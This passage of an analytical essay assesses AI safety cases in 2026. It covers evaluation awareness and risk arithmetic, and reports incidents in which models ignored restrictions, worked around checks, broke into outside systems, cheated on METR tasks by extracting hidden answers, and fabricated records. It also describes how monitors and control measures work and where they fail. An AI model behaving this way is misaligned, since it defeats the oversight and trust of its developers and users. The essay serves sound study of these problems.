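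The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not ask for an outside review of the August report, so the Anthropic report that covers the most capable models has had less formal outside scrutiny than the pilot, which concerned a model that both sides thought fairly safe. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recommends that the Trust ask for a review next time. He also thinks the report's 15 July cutoff is rather old for a document published a month later.

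### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is better evidence of what tests can miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. When OpenAI gave the model to some employees under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

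In one case, the model posted results publicly although it had been told to share them only inside the company. In another, it tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and worked around a check that should have stopped it. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Many of OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of steps that each looked acceptable.

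OpenAI withdrew the model and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained this one to retain them better. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

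The replay provides encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so they were likely to help. The model also did not always attempt the same thing twice, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should therefore begin with limited access, monitor closely and be ready to withdraw a model. It did not mention safety cases in that post.

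### The pauses of August and September

Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response to that incident and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment".

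OpenAI held the large run back because it lacked evidence that the run was safe. In effect, this required developers to show safety before proceeding, as a safety case would. It applied similar reasoning to alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

A real failure soon tested the new measures. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a gap in its restrictions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to examine it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, for 11 days according to the technology site IT Home. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came at "a real competitive cost",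 and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

That month, ordinary internal evaluations also led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to TheZvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found these faults before release because it had tests for them, whereas its tests of the long-running model had missed failures because they did not resemble the way employees used it.

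### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, which call for safety documentation before training runs continue, cover three technical areas. The table restates each area as a claim that a safety case for training would have to support. The evidence comes from accounts by 卜 and The Indian Express (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

| Claim | Evidence or measures that OpenAI proposes | A doubt the developer would have to answer |
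|---|---|---|
| Alignment training: the training does not teach the model to misbehave | Automated and manual checks of training data; graders that penalise cheating; limits on how often the model may recognise that it is being tested | A model might recognise a test without showing it |
| Containment: the model cannot act outside its permitted environment | Several layers of security; continual red-teaming with recent versions of frontier models; tamper-proof records | The model may become better at escaping as training continues |
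| Monitoring: staff will notice misbehaviour and stop it in time | Systems that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour; deadlines for answering alerts; automatic pauses | A new kind of misbehaviour may not trigger an alert |

OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's chain of thought from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. METR found the same weakness at Anthropic through its questions.

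The guidelines also require the team responsible for a training run to answer a dissenting report that a colleague writes about its safety case. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case. The leaders of the run are accountable for the argument, and OpenAI includes this in their performance assessments. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid, and the company must have a plan to pause training if a new finding undermines it. After a serious incident, OpenAI is supposed to publish its conclusions.

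These rules would address several faults in the Nimrod safety case, which few of the people who flew the aircraft had heard of. They leave other faults open, since OpenAI appoints the dissenter and employs the people with a veto. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that passed would need separate arguments for use by employees and customers. TheZvi thinks that following all the guidelines would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that they rely on lists of risks, which offer no protection against risks that nobody thought of.

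On 18 November, OpenAI announced it had introduced "new processes such as safety cases" and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research and monitoring. Its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

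By the end of November, OpenAI had not published a complete safety case, a numerical limit on the risk it would accept from a training run, or an outside assessment of any of its arguments. Its 30 November proposal for industry-wide thresholds gave no value for the first threshold. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI has set up a process, but they cannot judge whether any of the resulting arguments are sound. Anthropic's pilot also lacked a fixed limit, but anyone can read most of its argument and two critical reviews.

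Google DeepMind's practice is harder to assess because, despite promising to write safety cases, it has not given outsiders a case and review comparable to Anthropic's pilot. Google did take part in a study with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the four companies used internally. Having METR make the assessment avoids the bias of a company arguing for its own product, but it does not show whether Google DeepMind can make a sound argument for one of its models. The study also ended months before OpenAI's summer incidents, so it provides little evidence about the safeguards that failed or those that replaced them.

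### Whether a safety case would have caught the failures

OpenAI's tests missed important problems. We cannot tell whether a safety case would have caught them, because nobody has published one from before the incidents. But we can work out which assumptions a developer would have had to write down, and whether a reviewer could reasonably have questioned them at the time.

| Event | Assumption a safety case would have had to state | Could a reviewer have challenged it beforehand? |
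|---|---|---|
| The long-running model ignored restrictions | Tests designed for shorter tasks predict behaviour over hours or days | Yes, because the developer had built the model for much longer tasks |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | The isolated environment would hold, or something else would stop the agents if it did not | Yes, by asking what would happen if the isolation failed |
| A model in training reached the internet | The network restrictions had no gaps | Only in general terms; finding the gap required a technical check |
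| Anthropic ran chats without its filters | The classifiers covered all the traffic that needed them | Yes, by asking for records of where the classifiers were running |

The long-running model is the strongest example in favor of safety cases. A developer required to explain why its tests were relevant would have had to compare the length of the test tasks with that of the real ones, and the mismatch would have been obvious. But OpenAI could also have answered, truthfully, that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, and a reviewer with no example of a more persistent model might have accepted that.

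For the Hugging Face incident, the value of a safety case would have depended on what the reviewer's question led OpenAI to do. OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring on recordings of the agents' activity. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face. A safety case that persuaded OpenAI to install that monitoring earlier might have prevented the breach. However, the test does not show that a written argument would have led OpenAI to build the monitoring, and by the time of the test OpenAI already knew what kind of activity the system had to find.

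The September incident shows why argument cannot replace technical work. A team could have written a careful safety case for its network restrictions and still missed a configuration mistake. A good case would have required a backup safeguard, such as the monitoring OpenAI had by then, which caught the problem quickly.

A safety case's scope matters as much as the quality of its argument. All three OpenAI failures happened during testing, training or internal use, so even a flawless case for releasing a model would not have covered them. OpenAI's decision to start with training is a reasonable response to those failures, though it leaves the arguments for release to a separate process.

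Hindsight also makes these assumptions seem easier to spot than they would have been. A safety case for a frontier model might contain hundreds of claims, and a reviewer with limited time would have to guess which were weak, while someone who already knows about an incident can go straight to the relevant claim.

OpenAI's guidelines could eventually provide a fairer test, because anyone writing a dissenting report has to look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk independently before the run goes ahead. If OpenAI kept dated copies of these reports and let outsiders compare them with what happened later, researchers could count how many incidents the dissenters had foreseen and how many of their warnings were not followed by an incident. They could then ask whether people who had seen only the test results would have predicted incidents as well.

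## Whether the available evidence can support the argument

A critical reviewer can find the gaps in a safety case, but the developer may have no evidence to fill them. In AISI's post on safety cases, Buhl and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe, so nobody could write "full and correct safety cases". The open problems they listed included how far test results generalise and how to quantify confidence in an argument. Measurements from 2026 suggest that it gets harder to tell how far test results generalise as models improve.

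### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters most for claims about behaviour, because developers test a model's behaviour to predict how it will behave in use. The prediction can fail if the model tells testing apart from use.

Imagine a model that misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 2 per cent when it does not. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the testers will observe a rate of

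0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real tasks, the rate in use will be

0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81%

That is nearly four times as high. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise, and the 3/*n* bound would not help because it holds only if the trials represent real use.

Evaluations can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it realises that its actions there have no consequences.

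Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists clues that OpenAI thinks reveal to a model that it is being tested: inconsistent answers from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Newer models may recognize a setting as artificial even if earlier models did not.

A model's awareness of being tested can rise sharply during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite an increase for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned the possibility of a test in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later.

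Two OpenAI researchers, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), report more recent figures in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. According to Infobae, the six models they studied wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases. The models wrote the same in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases of comparable real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. These figures are lower bounds on awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

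Li and colleagues avoided this limitation by asking models directly. They collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had twelve models judge which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have developed naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

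The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the older models in its family. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answer honestly. Its results depend on the questions too. A set that worked well for one family of models could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

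The problem extends beyond American companies. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

To check whether its models recognise that they are being tested, Anthropic has an investigator review each audit record with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores the record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 per cent of records for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos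 5.2's behaviour. Readers can see that awareness affected behaviour in many audits, but not whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

### What awareness does to behaviour

Hsu and Arnesen's study is useful because it measured the effect. In their test, a model working on a long task comes across a warning and has to decide whether to heed it. All six models did between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real work.

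The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than their awareness of being tested. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. A model expecting planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning, because the warning might be one of them. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

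The test made these models look less safe than they were, but a safety case could not rely on this margin, because Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models. A later model might also guess the purpose correctly every time. Its score could then rise from the overall average of 46.1 per cent to about 61 per cent without any change in how it treats warnings in real work.

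Another experiment found the effect that developers usually fear, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a statement that the task belonged to a benchmark of "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding about purpose.

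A developer that cites a behaviour test therefore has to measure how awareness of being tested affects that model in that test. Anthropic has done something like this with an earlier Claude model. According to a passage from its system card, quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov, misaligned behaviour increased moderately when researchers inhibited one internal representation of being tested. Inhibiting other representations had much smaller effects. A developer could use the higher rate as the estimate in its safety case, though researchers cannot be sure that they have suppressed all of the model's awareness.

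Developers also have evidence beyond ordinary tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such discoveries prove that a fault exists, but an audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence because the model may have recognised that it was being audited. Monitoring of real work largely avoids that problem, but it is only available once people are using the model, so it can support a decision to widen access but not the decision to allow the first use.

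Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic intends to keep parallel lines of argument so that its conclusions do not depend on behaviour tests alone. This is sensible if the lines have different weaknesses, but Anthropic also warns that models may understand its monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken two of the lines at once.

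### One model with three time horizons

Capability measurements can be unstable too. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

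GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Assumption needed to read it as a measure of ability |
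|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are a fair guide to the discarded ones |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable | The model could have solved those tasks honestly |

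The lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust. Instead, it used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

In a safety case, the developer would have to choose a scoring rule before seeing the results and explain why it suited the claim. Suppose the claim is that the model cannot complete projects that take a person two working weeks, or 80 hours. Of the three methods, only the standard one supports this claim. Counting cheating as success is the cautious choice for an inability argument, because the developer must avoid underestimating the model. But that method gives a figure beyond what the tasks can measure.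 The developer would have to record that the test does not support the claim, then either close the loopholes and rerun it or use other evidence, as METR did. A reviewer would want to examine that evidence closely, since some of it came from OpenAI.

The cheating is also evidence about the model's behaviour, but it is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse misconduct. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A safety case that cites a low rate of misbehaviour therefore needs separate evidence that the monitors would have detected misbehaviour.

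OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How doubt accumulates

Even good evidence for each claim may leave considerable doubt about the whole argument. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its alignment work and safeguards. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that Apollo Research will examine about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developers:

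- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Suppose that a safety case needs all four claims and that a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each. The probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts:

P(at least one false) ≤ 4 × 5% = 20%

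The reviewer should therefore be at least 80 per cent confident that all four are true, however the claims depend on one another. If they are independent, the figure is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81 per cent. It could be as high as 95 per cent if all the doubts had a single cause, so that the claims were either all true or all false.

These figures apply to the conclusion only if the four claims together are enough to establish it. They would not be enough for a public release, because none of them covers what the model does for customers. Evaluation awareness could also reduce confidence in the claim about evaluations and red-teaming. If that confidence fell to 70 per cent, the minimum for all four claims would drop to 55 per cent, and the figure for independent claims to about 60 per cent.

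In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues did a similar calculation for part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. They examined the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and withdrawing the model within one day of finding that it is no longer safe. The argument also needs four assumptions connecting the evidence to these claims, which makes seven parts in all.

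Barrett and colleagues first tried some illustrative values, including 60 per cent confidence in detection, 90 per cent in revision and 80 per cent in withdrawal. Multiplying the values for all seven parts gave overall confidence of about 20 per cent. Adding up the doubts, which gives the minimum whatever the dependence, produced a negative number, so Barrett and colleagues rounded it up to zero. They then asked how confident a reviewer would have to be in each part to reach 95 per cent overall:

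0.95<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 99.27% (if the parts are independent)

1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 99.29% (whatever the dependence)

Barrett and colleagues chose the inputs behind the 20 per cent figure as an example, so it is not an estimate for any real model. The requirement of about 99.3 per cent is more informative because it depends only on the target and the number of parts. Barrett and colleagues expect this requirement to be very hard to meet, and a full safety case would have many more parts.

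They also estimated the probability that each defeater was justified, using language models as the expert panel in a version of the Delphi method, which combines expert estimates. The panel gave a 71 per cent probability that cyber risks could develop faster than monitoring could respond, and 67 per cent that developers had incentives not to shut a model down. Repeating the process ten times produced similar answers, but the estimates could still be inaccurate because the models may make the same mistakes every time.

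As Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation penalises careful authors, because every uncertain assumption they spell out lowers the total. The method also assumes that every claim is necessary. If two separate arguments each gave 80 per cent confidence in the same conclusion, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one was sound would be 96 per cent (1 − 0.2<sup>2</sup>). This is a good reason to look for different kinds of evidence, but the benefit shrinks if evaluation awareness undermines both arguments.

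Confidence in an argument is different from the risk that the argument describes. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to the record of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right on 19 days out of 20. A model may be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a reviewer who is 80 per cent confident in a safety case is not predicting a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

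Doubt about the argument can nevertheless overwhelm a very low estimate of risk. In Buhl and colleagues' imaginary case, the yearly probability of mass death has to be below 1 in 10 million. Suppose that reviewers are 80 per cent confident in the argument, and that the probability would be 1 in 10,000 if it were wrong. The possibility of error alone then contributes

0.2 × 1/10,000 = 1/50,000

That is 200 times the limit. To bring this contribution down to 1 in 10 million, the reviewers would need 99.9 per cent confidence in the whole argument. With four claims and no assumption about how they depend on one another, the reviewers could allow only 0.025 per cent doubt about each. The evidence from 2026 falls far short of justifying that much confidence in a claim about how a model will behave.

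### Whether a failed case makes a company wait

Critics conclude that developers claim more than they can support. A company that calls a risk "low" based on tests its models can recognise as tests is asking readers to trust its judgement. Presenting the claims and evidence in a diagram may make that judgement look more rigorous than it is, and confirmation bias makes this more likely.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Goemans and colleagues state that their template does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could be false. They expect even imperfect cases to make reasoning more rigorous and to show exactly where people disagree. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to produce credible numbers but thought that the attempt could improve a safety case. On this view, finding the gap between 80 per cent and 99.9 per cent is useful because it gives the developer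 a reason to wait.

Under Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues used, a claim counts as unsupported while any doubt about it is unresolved. So does every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion. Applied strictly, this rule would probably block any release that relied mainly on behaviour tests, because nobody has resolved the doubt about evaluation awareness.

A developer can proceed despite such a doubt by assessing the remaining risk and accepting it, but commercial pressure may encourage it to do so too readily. An honest assessment may also be impossible. For instance, to judge the danger of missing a new kind of cyberattack, experts would have to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has foreseen.

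OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives the defenders some support. In September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Besides holding back its largest training run, the company had already accepted significant costs and delays from stricter security in its research environments, Help Net Security reports. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing its model releases. These decisions show that a company under commercial pressure can wait for evidence, at least after a public security failure.

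The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker example, because OpenAI's tests had produced clearly bad results. TheZvi reports that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have served its commercial interests as well as addressed its safety concerns.

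Companies were less inclined to wait when the evidence was only inconclusive. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after concluding that it probably could not reliably detect when the model was deliberately underperforming. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 even though, as cheema notes, it acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety. Both companies had other evidence and may have been right to go ahead, but these releases suggest that a known weakness in the evidence does not normally stop a launch.

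The outside assessments at OpenAI could be a better test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding just for being unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If these reviewers found the evidence inadequate and OpenAI then delayed a model that customers wanted, the defenders would have much stronger support than they have now.
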